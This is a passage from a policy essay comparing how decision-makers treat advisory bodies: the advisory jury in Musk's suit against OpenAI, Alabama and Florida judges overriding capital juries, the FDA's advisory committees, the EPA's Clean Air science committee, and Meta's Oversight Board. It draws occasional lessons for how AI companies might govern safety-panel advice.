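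On the facts, Musk's position is formally the same as if Gonzalez Rogers had tried the case without a jury. The Ninth Circuit would overturn her finding on timing only if it was clearly wrong. That standard is hard to meet, but the standard for overturning a binding jury's finding is, if anything, harder. A judge also has to explain her findings, which gives the losing side something to attack, whereas a binding jury can simply tick a box. The advisory format therefore made an appeal slightly easier than a binding verdict would have.

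The jury's advisory role may have closed off one ground for Musk's appeal. Lawyers who lose before a binding jury often argue that the judge misdescribed the law to the jurors, but that argument usually fails after an advisory verdict because the jurors' decision did not determine the result. Musk can still argue that the judge herself misunderstood the law, for instance on when the three years began, and the Ninth Circuit would not defer to her on that.

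Fortune, citing Reuters, reported that the judge suggested Musk might have difficulty on appeal because the timing of his suit was a factual issue. The same reason would have applied if there had been no jury.

Musk could also argue that the judge deferred to the jury without weighing the evidence herself. Even if the Ninth Circuit agreed, it would usually send the case back to the same judge to write proper findings.

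If an appeal succeeded on timing, the court would still have to decide whether OpenAI had breached a trust, because the jury never did. With a binding jury, that would probably mean repeating much of the trial, but after an advisory verdict the judge could in principle decide the remaining issues herself from the evidence she has already heard.

### Death sentences against the jury's advice

Until 2017, judges in Alabama had a similar freedom to ignore a jury's advice in death penalty cases, and they used it often. After a conviction for capital murder, the jury heard further evidence and voted for either death or life imprisonment without parole. The judge could then impose the sentence the jury had rejected.

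The Equal Justice Initiative's *The Death Penalty in Alabama* (2011), in a summary that the organisation later updated, counts 112 overrides since 1976. In 91 percent of them, the judge replaced a life verdict with a death sentence, and in the rest, the judge imposed a life sentence after the jury had voted for death. By the organisation's count, nearly 20 percent of the people on the state's death row were there because of an override.

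The Equal Justice Initiative, an advocacy organisation that represents people on death row, opposed judicial override, but its total is a count of public court judgments, which others can check. The 91 percent figure describes only the overrides, so it doesn't show how often judges rejected each kind of verdict. In an invented example, if juries had returned 200 life verdicts and 400 death verdicts, judges would have rejected 51 percent of the life verdicts and about 2.5 percent of the death verdicts. If juries had instead returned 1,000 life verdicts and 100 death verdicts, judges would have rejected about 10 percent of each, and the 91 percent would not indicate a leaning towards death. The second case is far-fetched for Alabama, but a claim about how judges treated the juries' advice still requires the number of verdicts of each kind.

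Alabama had almost no standard for when a judge could override a jury's sentencing recommendation in a capital case. State law required the judge to consider the recommendation, and in *Harris v. Alabama* (1995) the US Supreme Court held that the Constitution did not require judges to give it any particular weight. Florida's standard was much stricter. In *Tedder v. State* (1975), the Florida Supreme Court ruled that a judge could impose death after a life recommendation only if the facts favouring death were so clear that "virtually no reasonable person could differ". Delaware's highest court later drew on this test.

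The Tedder rule created a heavy presumption in favor of a jury's recommendation of life. A judge who disagreed still had to follow the recommendation if reasonable people could side with the jurors. The presumption did not cover recommendations of death, so judges remained free to impose a life sentence instead.

If strict standards protect a jury's advice from being overruled, Florida should have had few overrides from 1975 onwards. Justice Sonia Sotomayor gave figures on overrides in her 2013 dissent from the US Supreme Court's refusal to hear *Woodward v. Alabama*. They cover only cases in which a judge imposed a death sentence after the jury had recommended life.

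| Period | Alabama | Florida |
|---|---|---|
| 1980s | 30 | 89 |
| 1990s | 44 | 26 |
| 2000 to 2013 | 26 | 0 |

Florida's strict Tedder rule did not stop trial judges from overriding juries dozens of times in the 1980s. Florida had far more overrides than Alabama in that decade, but it is a larger state with more murder trials, so the totals do not show that its judges were more willing to override.

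The rule's wording stayed the same while its enforcement changed. In a 1988 opinion in *Grossman v. State*, Justice Leander Shaw of the Florida Supreme Court reported that his court had upheld 11 of 15 overrides on direct appeal in 1984 and 1985, but only 2 of 11 in 1986 and 1987. Shaw thought this would discourage trial judges from overriding juries, and over the following decade they did so far less often. Florida judges imposed no death sentences by override after 1999.

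These counts are small, and other things changed in Florida. In 1994 the state replaced life with the possibility of parole after 25 years with life without parole, which gave judges less reason to think a life verdict too lenient. Juries may also have changed which cases they recommended for life. The timing therefore fits the idea that enforcement mattered but doesn't prove it. It is evidence against the idea that the wording of a standard is enough. In an AI company, a rule that the chief executive may override a safety panel only on "clear and convincing" evidence would probably work as the Tedder rule did in the early 1980s, unless somebody outside the chief executive's control regularly reversed the overrides that failed the test.

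### Elected judges

Alabama elects its judges in partisan elections, and Sotomayor concluded that they appeared to have given in to electoral pressure. In a notorious murder case, a judge could override a jury's life verdict to avoid being attacked by an opponent as soft on crime, and could then present the death sentence to voters as proof of toughness. Voters may have preferred the override, so the publicity that is supposed to protect advice by making it harder to reject may not have done so here.

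The Equal Justice Initiative's report found that overrides made up 30 percent of new death sentences in Alabama in 2008, an election year, and 7 percent in 1997, when there was no election. This suggests that elections influence overrides, but the evidence is weak because it compares only two years out of more than thirty and the numbers behind the percentages are small. If a state imposes ten death sentences in a year, a single override changes the share by ten percentage points. Alabama's trial judges also serve staggered six-year terms, so many were not up for election in 2008.

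A better test would check whether each judge rejected more life verdicts as that judge's own election approached. *Accountability and Coercion* (2004), Gregory Huber and Sanford Gordon's study of Pennsylvania trial judges, used this approach for ordinary prison sentences and found that they grew longer as a judge's re-election approached. The study supports the idea that elections influence how judges punish, but it did not involve advisory juries and cannot show how many of Alabama's overrides were due to elections.

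Comparing the three states does not separate the effect of elections from the effect of the override standard. Delaware appointed its judges and had a strict standard, at least for much of the period, and it had very few overrides from life to death. Alabama elected its judges and had a weak standard, so either difference could explain the gap in overrides between the two states. Florida also elects its trial judges, although without party labels, and its overrides still stopped, so elections alone do not make overrides inevitable. None of the three states combined appointed judges with a weak standard, which would be needed to see how much restraint comes from job security alone.

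A jury's recommendation of life also meant somewhat different things in the two states. A Florida jury that split six to six counted as recommending life, but an Alabama jury needed at least seven votes for life. An override in Alabama therefore always went against a majority of the jurors, while one in Florida might go against only half of them, which makes Alabama's record look worse.

### Why followed advice was not enough

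The US Supreme Court struck down Florida's system in *Hurst v. Florida* (2016), although the judge in that case had agreed with the jury. Timothy Hurst's jury recommended death by seven votes to five for the murder of a co-worker, and the judge imposed the sentence after making her own findings. The Court held that this violated the Sixth Amendment, which requires a jury to find every fact that the law makes necessary for a death sentence. Florida law made the sentence depend on the judge's findings, and the Court wrote that a jury's "mere recommendation is not enough."

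Florida argued that the jury could not have recommended death without finding the necessary facts. The Court refused to treat the recommendation as a finding, even though Florida judges had to give it great weight. In a lawsuit like Musk's, the parties have no constitutional right to a jury, so the judge may find the facts with a jury only advising. Where the law requires the jury to make the finding, an advisory verdict is not enough, even if the judge agrees with it.

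Florida and Delaware both ended override in 2016. Under Florida's new law, a judge had to accept a life verdict but could still impose life after a jury voted for death. Alabama's courts held that their own system remained constitutional after *Hurst* because Alabama juries did find the fact that made a defendant eligible for execution. The state legislature abolished override anyway on April 11, 2017, and made the jury's choice binding, whether for life or death. Alabama judges therefore also lost the power to impose life after a jury voted for death, which they had used about ten times.

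The new law left open what should happen to people whom judges had already sentenced to death against a jury's vote. Alabama prosecutors argue that it does not affect earlier cases, and the Equal Justice Initiative reports that they are still seeking to execute prisoners whose juries chose life. The argument for their position is that these sentences were lawful when the judges passed them, and that few sentences would be final if every change in procedure reopened them. The argument against it is that these juries' votes for life would be binding today. Kenneth Smith's jury voted eleven to one for life in 1996, but the judge sentenced him to death. Alabama executed him in January 2024, almost seven years after it ended judges' power to overrule such votes.

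## How often the FDA overrides its expert committees

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell a medicine or medical device in the United States, and it sometimes asks a committee of outside experts to vote first. Researchers can count both the votes the FDA followed and those it overrode, whereas the Alabama figures cover only overrides.

### From question to decision

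The FDA controls most of what happens before a committee votes. It has about 30 committees, according to *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO. It generally appoints members for terms of up to four years after a public call for nominations, and it can add temporary members for a single meeting. The two committees that review opioids each have eleven core voting members, one of whom represents consumers.

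The FDA office reviewing a product usually decides whether to call an advisory committee meeting. When a drug contains a new active ingredient, the agency still has that choice, but the consumer group Public Citizen points out that the law requires it either to refer the drug to a committee before approval or to explain in writing why it did not.

FDA staff also write the questions committees answer. Some are for discussion and at least one is usually for a vote, according to the newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills. The wording can shape the advice. A committee might vote on whether a drug works, whether its benefits outweigh its risks, or whether the agency should wait for another trial, and a member could reasonably answer yes to all three.

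At the meeting, the company and the FDA's reviewers present their analyses, members of the public speak, and the committee votes. The agency then approves the product or sends the company a "complete response letter", which explains why it will not approve the application as it stands. Under the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, federal advisory committees have only an advisory role unless a statute or the president provides otherwise. The FDA does not have to meet any set standard to depart from a committee's vote on a drug.

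### Disagreement with one vote in five

*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) examined 376 meetings on drugs and medical devices that ended in a vote between 2008 and 2015. What the FDA did over the following year differed from the committee's majority vote in 83 cases, or 22 percent. The table draws on the counts in *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree* (Brennan, 2019) and in BioWorld (2019).

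| Subject of the vote | Meetings | FDA stricter than committee | FDA more lenient | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New product | 271 | 48 | 8 | 21% |
| New use of an approved product | 78 | 13 | 1 | 18% |
| Safety action, such as a new warning | 27 | 1 | 12 | 48% |

The FDA was stricter than its committees in 62 of the 83 disagreements, or 75 percent. In disagreements about safety, however, it was nearly always more lenient, because it did not add a warning or take another step that the committee wanted. In 73 of the 83 cases, the committee recommended an action that the FDA did not take within the year.

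A practical reason for this pattern is that a committee has to vote at its meeting on the evidence it has, whereas the FDA can ask the company for more data and decide later. Zhang also suggested to BioWorld that the agency might hold back on safety measures to preserve its credibility, but the counts cannot show whether it does.

The 75 percent figure has the same weakness as the figure for Alabama's judges, since it depends on how many votes of each kind there were. According to MedCity News, the study found that the FDA was stricter after 23 percent of favourable votes and more lenient after 19 percent of unfavourable ones. These rates are nearly equal, but the committees voted yes much more often. The rates differ more when the safety votes are left out. The percentages imply that the committees opposed approval between about 80 and 100 times, and the FDA approved the product anyway in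 nine of those cases, or roughly one in ten.

The FDA disagreed with its committees more often when their votes were split. It may give more weight to united committees, but the same pattern would appear if it ignored the votes entirely. Split votes tend to come from hard cases, so if the agency judged each case as just one more expert from the same pool, it would disagree with an 8–5 majority about 38 percent of the time and with a 10–1 majority about 9 percent.

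Zhang and colleagues found no significant link between disagreement between the FDA and its committees and any of four factors: members' conflicts of interest, the views of public speakers, media coverage, and signs that patients lacked other treatments. These results are limited evidence that no link exists, partly because a 2007 law had restricted how many members could have conflicts, which left little variation to study. The researchers measured media coverage by counting articles in three newspapers during the six months before each meeting, so they would have missed a campaign that began after the vote.

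### Why a later study points the other way

Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, examined 409 meetings of the FDA's committees on human drugs from 2010 through 2021. By November 30, 2022, the agency's actions matched 262 of the 298 votes the researchers could compare, or 88 percent. When the FDA and a committee disagreed about a new drug, the FDA had usually approved it. This seems to contradict the earlier study.

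Most of the contradiction arises because the researchers waited different lengths of time before checking the outcome. Daval and colleagues reported their results for new drugs at two points in time.

| | One year after the vote | By November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Not approved despite a vote in favour | 22 of 149 (15%) | 5 of 147 (3%) |
| Approved despite a vote against | 8 of 66 (12%) | 20 of 60 (33%) |

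The totals in the second column are smaller because the researchers dropped eight votes that a later vote on the same drug had replaced. After one year, the FDA had been stricter than its committee in 22 of 30 disagreements, or 73 percent, almost the same share that Zhang and colleagues found. The FDA kept approving more of the drugs after that, and each approval removed a disagreement if the committee had voted yes or created one if it had voted no. This process had already begun in Zhang's data, where 29 of the 48 new products that the FDA first turned down later won approval.

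A third count fits this explanation. 3D Communications, a firm that prepares companies for committee meetings, looked at 133 meetings from 2017 through 2022 and recorded only the FDA's first decision after each. Pink Sheet's *Advisory Committee Disagreement With US FDA On Approval Decisions* reports that the agency refused twelve products a committee had backed and approved six a committee had rejected.

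Differences between the samples explain much of the remaining gap between the two studies' results. Zhang and colleagues included 2008 and 2009, when almost half of the FDA's stricter decisions took place, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA goes against AdComm votes 22% of the time, study finds*. Daval and colleagues began in 2010 and left out devices. They also allowed the agency years to act on safety advice before counting a disagreement, and found only three disagreements in 26 safety votes.

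The one-year figures better measure how often the FDA overrides its committees. If the FDA asks for another trial and approves the drug three years later, it has not necessarily rejected the committee's advice, which was based on older evidence. The median time from vote to approval was 700 days after a negative vote and 74 days after a positive one. Even a quick approval can be based on new information. In 2019, the FDA approved the cancer drug selinexor after a committee voted 8–5 to wait for a larger trial, but the agency had seen confidential early data from that trial.

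The FDA could have asked its committees to vote again when new evidence came in, but it rarely did. Daval and colleagues found only eight repeat votes. In six of them, a committee that had opposed a drug now supported it, and the FDA then approved all six. Those drugs may have had unusually good new evidence, so the committees that weren't asked again might not have changed their minds.

### Aducanumab and eteplirsen

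The best-known override involved aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that Biogen sold as Aduhelm. Biogen stopped two large trials in 2019 because the drug seemed to be failing, then reported that a fuller analysis of one trial showed a small benefit. In November 2020, the FDA asked its neurology committee whether that trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten of the eleven members voted no and the other was uncertain.

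The FDA approved aducanumab in June 2021 under a different test. Its accelerated approval pathway accepts an indirect sign that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit, and the drug did remove amyloid plaques, protein deposits in the brain that are associated with Alzheimer's disease. According to Pink Sheet, the agency had told the committee that it was not considering this pathway, so the committee never advised on whether the drug qualified for it. An agency that changes the test can depart from its experts' advice without claiming that they were wrong.

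Three members of the committee resigned. One of them, Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard Medical School, called the decision possibly the worst approval he could remember (quoted in Coalition for Healthcare Communication, *Only 6 Percent of Novel Drug Approvals in 2021 Involved Advisory Committee*, 2022). He also co-wrote the 2023 study with Daval. The study's counts come from public records, but he was a party to the dispute that prompted some of this research.

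The FDA's acting commissioner asked for an inspector general's investigation, and two committees of the House of Representatives ran their own. FDA officials told the House investigators that they had relied on data from several drug programmes, which were not available when the advisory committee met. The House report criticised the approval process and called for rules on briefing papers that the FDA and a company write together for an advisory committee, as they had for aducanumab.

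The drug failed commercially despite its approval. In 2022, Medicare, the public insurer that covers most older Americans, limited payment for it to patients in clinical trials. Few people received it, and Biogen announced in January 2024 that it would stop selling the drug. The committee's objections may have contributed to the failure, but Medicare reviewed the evidence itself, so it's hard to say how much the vote mattered.

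After the dispute, 3D Communications surveyed committee members, and a majority wanted a threshold above which a negative vote would block approval. This would have made some negative votes binding while leaving positive votes advisory. But in February 2023, Robert Califf, then the FDA's commissioner, said that committees did not exist to produce "gladiator votes" and that career officials should decide on approval, according to Worst Pills, Best Pills.

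Califf had faced a similar dispute before. In April 2016, a committee considered eteplirsen, a treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease that mainly affects boys. The committee voted 7–3 against full approval, with three abstentions, and 8–5 against accelerated approval, although one member of the majority said afterwards that he had meant to vote yes. Families campaigned for the drug, and the FDA approved it that September.

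The agency's own reviewers had also opposed eteplirsen. Janet Woodcock, the head of the FDA's drug centre, overruled them, and Califf let her decision stand. A count that treats the FDA as one decision-maker would record this as a disagreement between the agency and its advisers, even though the advisers and the agency's scientists largely agreed. A committee's vote may therefore strengthen one group inside an agency against another, even if that group loses.

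### Fewer meetings

The number of drug committee meetings in Daval's data fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021. Lawrence (2026) reports in *As controversial decisions mount, FDA shuns public advisory meetings* that the FDA held 38 meetings across all its committees in 2024 and 14 in 2025.

Some of the recent fall was deliberate. In September 2025, George Tidmarsh, then head of the drug centre, said that the agency "would like to get away" from votes on individual drugs. KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs* reports that he thought the meetings took a great deal of work and were redundant now that the FDA published its complete response letters. Peter Lurie, a former FDA official, replied that such letters explain a decision after the agency has made it, whereas meetings gather views beforehand. Lurie's argument is stronger, because a letter can make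 a decision more transparent but cannot improve it.

Staff cuts and turnover also contributed to the FDA going nine months without a committee meeting on a drug application, until April 30, 2026. In April 2025, the health department fired most of the people who organised committee meetings. The drug centre had five directors that year, some in favour of committees and some against.

The FDA also departed from its committees more often in 2025. BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*, citing the investment bank Jefferies, counts three disagreements in seven votes, compared with a rate of 16 percent from 2020 to 2024. The agency approved two drugs after negative votes and refused one after a positive vote. Seven votes are too few to establish a change, because three or more disagreements would occur about 9 percent of the time even if the true rate were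 still 16 percent.

Meanwhile, the FDA began holding "expert panels", whose members give short talks one after another and do not vote. *Experts argue recent FDA expert panels may violate FACA requirements* (Craven, 2026) summarises an article in which Daval and Kesselheim argue that the agency is exploiting a gap in the Federal Advisory Committee Act. A federal appeals court held in 1993 that the Act applies when an agency seeks advice from people "as a group, and not as a collection of individuals". A panel whose members each speak only for themselves may therefore escape the Act's rules on open meetings and published documents. Daval and Kesselheim think a court could still find the panels unlawful, but Genevieve Kanter, a health policy researcher at the University of Southern California, doubts that anyone has enough to gain from suing.

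FDA committees resumed voting on individual products in the summer of 2026. In July, narrow majorities of one committee favoured letting pharmacies make medicines from four peptides that the FDA had restricted over safety concerns (Fidler, 2026, *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*). If the FDA now lifts the restrictions, that will be weak evidence of the committee's influence, because the committee's votes also suited the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who had earlier replaced the members of a separate vaccine committee.

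A week later, another committee voted 10–3 that the trial results for Replimune's melanoma treatment were clinically meaningful, although the FDA had refused the product twice and FDA scientists still had concerns. The same week, advisers found that Capricor had not proved the benefits of its cell therapy for heart disease in Duchenne patients. The FDA had cancelled a meeting on that therapy in 2025 and then refused it without holding one.

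The FDA refused Capricor's therapy again in November 2026, matching the committee's vote. But the agency cited "serious data integrity violations" as its reason, according to Wu (2026), in *FDA again turns back Capricor Duchenne cell therapy*. A researcher would record this as agreement, even though the FDA might have refused the therapy whatever the committee said.

It is unclear how long the revival will last. In September 2026, the FDA (2026) called its committees "a cornerstone" of its work and began a national search for new members. Lawrence had reported in March that the White House now had to approve new members, which career staff used to do. Sara Brenner has since become acting commissioner, replacing the one who announced the search.

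### What the agreement rate leaves out

The votes and the decisions are clearly related. One year after the vote, the FDA's decisions on new drugs matched 86 percent of the votes in Daval's data. If the agency had ignored the votes but approved drugs at the same overall rate, about 55 percent would have matched by chance.

The agreement between the FDA and its committees may still reflect shared views more than persuasion. Daval and colleagues add that the agency may set up a meeting to favour the answer it wants. Persuasion and shared views are hard to separate because the committee hears the FDA reviewers' analysis before it votes. If the reviewers are sceptical and both the committee and the agency then say no, the reviewers may have influenced both.

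The agency also chooses which cases to send to a committee. It tends to send important new kinds of treatment and difficult decisions, and sometimes calls a committee to settle a dispute among its own staff. This selection would make the figures understate the committees' influence, because few of the matches would come from easy cases. But some FDA staff told Lawrence that the agency had also held meetings for political cover, and committees called for that purpose will often agree with the agency without affecting its decisions.

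The agreement rate also rises when an agency doesn't consult its committees on cases where it expects to disagree with them. Suppose an agency sends 50 cases to its committees and departs from the advice in 10, so the agreement rate is 80 percent. The next year it faces the same 50 cases but withholds 8 of those 10. It now agrees in 40 of 42 cases, or 95 percent, although it is no more willing to follow advice than before. Something like this happened with Covid-19 boosters in 2021. The FDA's vaccine committee declined to endorse a third Pfizer dose for the general population, and a few months later the FDA authorised one without consulting the committee again.

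The scope for this kind of selection has grown. Committees reviewed 59 percent of the new drugs that the FDA approved in 2011 but only 6 percent of those it approved in 2021 (Craven, 2022, *FDA's use of adcomms prior to drug approval decreased*). The 2011 share was unusually high, but 6 percent is also far below the 37 percent that the consultancy McKinsey found for 2001 to 2010. The agreement rate for drugs approved in 2021 therefore covers only about one in seventeen of them, which the agency selected for review.

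## When the decision-maker must answer the advice in public

The FDA seldom has to defend an override in court. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which sets limits on air pollution in the United States, has had to more than once, because the law requires it to explain important departures from one committee's advice. Meta must also reply publicly to its Oversight Board's policy recommendations, but no judge reviews the replies.

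### The Clean Air Act's duty to explain

For each common pollutant, the EPA sets a primary standard, which must protect public health with "an adequate margin of safety", and a secondary standard, which protects things like crops and visibility. It must review both every five years. In 1977 Congress created the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee to check this work and recommend changes. The head of the EPA appoints the committee's seven members and can replace them. Outside specialists join them to review particular pollutants.

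Section 307(d)(3) of the Clean Air Act requires the EPA to summarise the committee's recommendations when it proposes a standard, and to give its reasons if the proposal "differs in any important respect" from them. Section 307(d)(6) applies the same duty to the final rule. The EPA may still choose any standard it can justify, but states, companies and campaign groups can challenge its choice in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Congress wanted the judges to have the committee's views when reviewing the standard.

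The judges defer heavily to the EPA on scientific data. They check mainly that it considered the important evidence and explained its choice rationally, and they do not decide whether the committee was right. In practice, a letter from the committee gives challengers a list of objections the EPA should have answered.

### Fine particles: a departure the court sent back

Fine particles are specks no more than 2.5 micrometres across that come mostly from burning fuel and can damage the heart and lungs. In 1997 the EPA limited them to an annual average of 15 micrograms per cubic metre of air, with a separate limit of 65 for a single day. In January 2006 it proposed to cut the daily limit to 35 and keep the annual limit at 15. The committee had already objected to keeping the annual limit unchanged, and that March it recommended an annual limit of 13 to 14.

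Studies in Phoenix, Santa Clara County, California, and eight Canadian cities had linked short-term exposure to health problems in places where the annual average was below 15. The committee also pointed out that some cities with fairly high annual averages would rarely exceed 35 on any one day, so the new daily limit would do little for people there.

The EPA kept the annual limit at 15 in its final rule of October 2006. It did not dispute the committee's points about the short-term studies, but thought it "more appropriate" to use them for the daily limit. In *American Farm Bureau Federation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2009), three D.C. Circuit judges held that this did not adequately explain why the EPA had rejected the advice. The agency had used short-term studies to set the annual limit in 1997 and gave no good reason for stopping. It expected the daily limit to clean the air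 on ordinary days too, as had happened in Philadelphia and Los Angeles, but controls on other pollutants had probably caused those improvements. The court also thought the EPA had dismissed two studies of children's lungs too quickly.

The court considered only arguments that each side had made before the EPA decided. It refused to consider a defence that the agency's lawyers first raised in their brief. It also ignored a letter that the committee sent on September 29, 2006, shortly after the head of the EPA had signed the rule. An adviser's objection won't count in court if it is first raised after the decision, though it may still persuade the newspapers.

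The EPA won on other points where it had disagreed with its own experts. Both the committee and the agency's staff thought that a computer assessment of the health risks was reliable. On one assumption about where harm begins, it predicted 3,700 premature deaths in nine cities under the EPA's standards, and up to 80 percent fewer with an annual limit of 12. The EPA declined to rely on it because the underlying studies had not settled whether fine particles are harmless below some level. The judges accepted this because the agency had explained its doubts in full. They did not accept its dismissal of the three other studies, because it had not given a proper reason.

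The court told the EPA to reconsider the annual limit but left it in force in the meantime, since striking it down would have removed existing protection. The EPA lowered the limit to 12 in December 2012, more than six years after it rejected the advice. By then a new administration was in office and another regular review had taken place, so the ruling was probably not the only cause.

### Ozone: a departure the court upheld

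In October 2006 the committee's ozone panel of 23 scientists unanimously recommended cutting the primary standard for ozone from 0.08 parts per million to between 0.060 and 0.070. The EPA chose 0.075 in March 2008. Several states and environmental groups sued because they thought this was too weak, while Mississippi and several industry groups sued because they thought it was too strict. The D.C. Circuit upheld the 0.075 primary standard against both challenges in *State of Mississippi v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2013).

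Although this departure looks much like the one over fine particles, the court upheld it, largely because of how the committee had written its advice. The court held that if the EPA disagrees with the committee's science, it needs a sound scientific reason, which the judges will check against the evidence. If the EPA accepts the science but disagrees about policy, such as how large a margin of safety is adequate, the judges ask only for a rational explanation.

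The ozone panel had not separated its scientific findings from its policy advice. It wrote that "overwhelming scientific evidence" supported a limit no higher than 0.070, but never made clear whether it thought people would be harmed at 0.070 or simply considered 0.070 a prudent limit. The D.C. Circuit said that the EPA's general remarks about uncertainty would have been "unacceptable" if the panel had concluded that harm was likely at that level. Because the panel had not, the judges treated the dispute as one about policy and deferred to the EPA. They wrote that the panel "must be precise about the basis for its recommendations".

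Individual comments from panel members, included in the committee's letters, also helped the EPA. A key experiment had tested only thirty volunteers at a time, and one adviser called its number of data points "pitiful". Another thought the changes in lung function might be normal variation. The court cited both comments when it found the EPA's doubts reasonable, even though the panel had voted unanimously for a lower limit.

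An AI safety panel could apply this directly. If the panel says "We recommend against release", a chief executive can reply that the company accepts a little more risk. "In our tests, people with no training completed the dangerous step in six attempts out of ten" is harder to dismiss, because the chief executive has to find something wrong with the tests. Experts might overstate their certainty to make their advice harder to reject, but the court's reasoning gives them an alternative. A committee can admit that the evidence is uncertain and still state, as its scientific judgement, that harm is likely. The EPA would then have to answer that judgement on scientific grounds.

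The two cases covered four standards on which the EPA had departed from the committee's advice.

| Standard | Committee's advice | EPA's choice | Outcome in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine particles, health | Annual average of 13–14 µg/m³ | 15 µg/m³ | Sent back |
| Fine particles, visibility | 20–30 µg/m³ over 4 or 8 midday hours | Same as the health standards | Sent back |
| Ozone, health | 0.060–0.070 ppm | 0.075 ppm | Upheld |
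| Ozone, plants | A separate limit on exposure over a season | Same as the health standard | Sent back |

The duty to explain had less effect than the EPA's three defeats out of four suggest. The EPA lost on visibility and plants mainly because it had not specified what level of air quality the public welfare needs, which the Clean Air Act requires it to do. Only the rulings on the two health standards turned on how well it had explained its departure from the advice, and it lost one and won the other.

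Legal Planet's *The importance of outside advisors and career staff* (2009) concluded from the first case that such experts' views carry weight in court even after political appointees override them. That seems right, but court cases probably miss much of the duty's effect, because nobody will sue when it leads the EPA to follow advice it would otherwise have rejected.

The EPA must explain a standard it issues, but it could put off a stricter one without giving the court an explanation to review. While the ozone case was pending, the EPA reconsidered and proposed a limit of between 0.060 and 0.070, as the committee had advised. The White House rejected the proposal, according to Troutman's *D.C. Circuit Defers to EPA Judgment on Ozone Standard* (2013), a law firm's note on the ruling. Several parties challenged the EPA's retreat, but the court dismissed their petitions because the agency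 had taken no final action that judges could review. The EPA adopted 0.070 in October 2015, nine years after the committee's letter.

### Rulings and recommendations at the Oversight Board

Meta has seven days to carry out the Oversight Board's ruling on a post and sixty days to respond to its policy recommendations. Most cases come from users who have lost an appeal within Meta, though Meta can also refer cases. The Board selects a very small share of them. The Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* describes three kinds of decision, all binding. A standard decision follows an in-depth review and includes recommendations. An expedited decision deals quickly with an urgent case. A summary decision covers a case in which Meta reversed its original decision on the post after the Board selected the case.

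Summary decisions show that the Board can get a post restored or removed before it rules. Meta may reverse itself to avoid an embarrassing loss, as the inequality about exposure would predict. Or perhaps nobody at Meta looked carefully at the post until the Board picked it. Users whose posts the Board doesn't pick don't get this second look.

A ruling can matter a good deal to the person or organisation involved. When Meta took down a video in which Taiwanese authorities warned people about scams, the Board overturned the removal and Meta reversed its decision. But the Board has issued only about 200 decisions since it began work in 2020, so most of its possible influence on Meta's billions of users comes through its recommendations.

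Meta had responded to 326 recommendations by the end of 2025, according to its own *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026). At the 75 percent adoption rate that Yoshino and Lemos give, roughly 245 led to some change and about 80 led to none. But people describe the 75 percent in different ways. In *Meta isn't setting its Oversight Board free just yet*, it is the share of recommendations that led Meta to agree to at least some changes, and a company can take years to make a change it has agreed to.

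Meta and the Board both track what happens to the Board's recommendations. Meta publishes its progress, and a committee of the Board assesses Meta's responses and publishes its own findings. The Board separates the recommendations that Meta has shown, through published information, that it carried out from those that Meta only reports having carried out. This is a sensible precaution, because a high count of completed recommendations makes Meta look responsive and the Board look effective, so neither has much reason to keep it low.

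Some results are specific enough for outsiders to judge. After advice from the Board, Meta began sending users more specific notices when it removes content that a government has reported as breaking local law. Turner reports that over a year, the rate at which Meta notified users rose by 9 percent on Facebook and 16 percent on Instagram. For content restricted under local law, the rate approached 100 percent. This is an improvement for those users, but the 75 percent figure counts it the same as a change to what billions of people may post.

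Since 2024, Meta has reported publicly on its progress with the Board's recommendations every six months instead of every quarter. Meta says this lets its staff work on the recommendations despite "bandwidth and resource constraints". In the quarters between, it updates the Board confidentially, according to Meta's *H1 2024 Bi-Annual Report on the Oversight Board*. The reason may be genuine, but a weak response harms Meta only if it is publicized, and the change leaves outsiders with less information.

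Nobody can send a poor explanation back to Meta the way a judge can send one back to the EPA. In Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*, a founding member of the Board proposes a partial substitute, in which the Board would present its annual report directly to Meta's directors and make it available to shareholders before their annual meeting. Directors and shareholders have some power over management, although Meta's other shareholders have less than those at most companies because Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes.

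### Meta's change of policy in January 2025

On January 7, 2025, Meta announced that it would stop using outside fact-checkers in the United States and replace them with Community Notes, a system in which users add context to posts. It also loosened its rules on speech about subjects such as immigration and gender. This was probably the biggest change to Meta's content policy since the Board began work.

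It is unclear whether Meta consulted the Board first. Meta can ask the Board for an opinion before it changes a policy, but it doesn't have to. In rulings that April, the Board criticised Meta for announcing the changes hastily and outside its usual procedure, which suggests that Meta had not put the plan to the Board for a proper review.

Parts of the change may have suited the Board anyway. Many of its rulings had restored posts that Meta was wrong to take down, and Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) says the company had since cut its enforcement mistakes in the United States by more than 75 percent. That figure is Meta's own and comes from an effort to reduce wrongful removals, so it provides little information about harmful posts that Meta now leaves up. If Meta moved towards the Board's view for its own commercial or political reasons, the Board did not cause the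 move.

Meta asked its Oversight Board for advice about taking Community Notes to other countries. The Board accepted the request in the second half of 2025, and Turner wrote that its opinion would cover which factors Meta should consider in a rollout abroad and how to weigh them. The request was mostly about how to expand, but the Board's opinion also touched on whether ending fact-checking had been a good idea. CNET's *Meta Gets Called Out by Its Own Oversight Board* (2026) reported in March that the Board's review suggested Community Notes were not an effective substitute for the fact-checking programme.

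By September, Meta was planning to test the system in 16 countries outside the United States, and the Board again saw both risks and possible benefits for free expression, according to *Meta* (2026), a German news report. A limited test does not necessarily override the Board's advice, since a cautious adviser might suggest one. But the Board seems to have had more say over how fast the change happened than over whether it happened. The EPA has less room to decide before getting advice, because its committee reviews each air standard on a schedule set by law. The agency therefore normally has the committee's advice when it decides.

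### A small remit and one source of money

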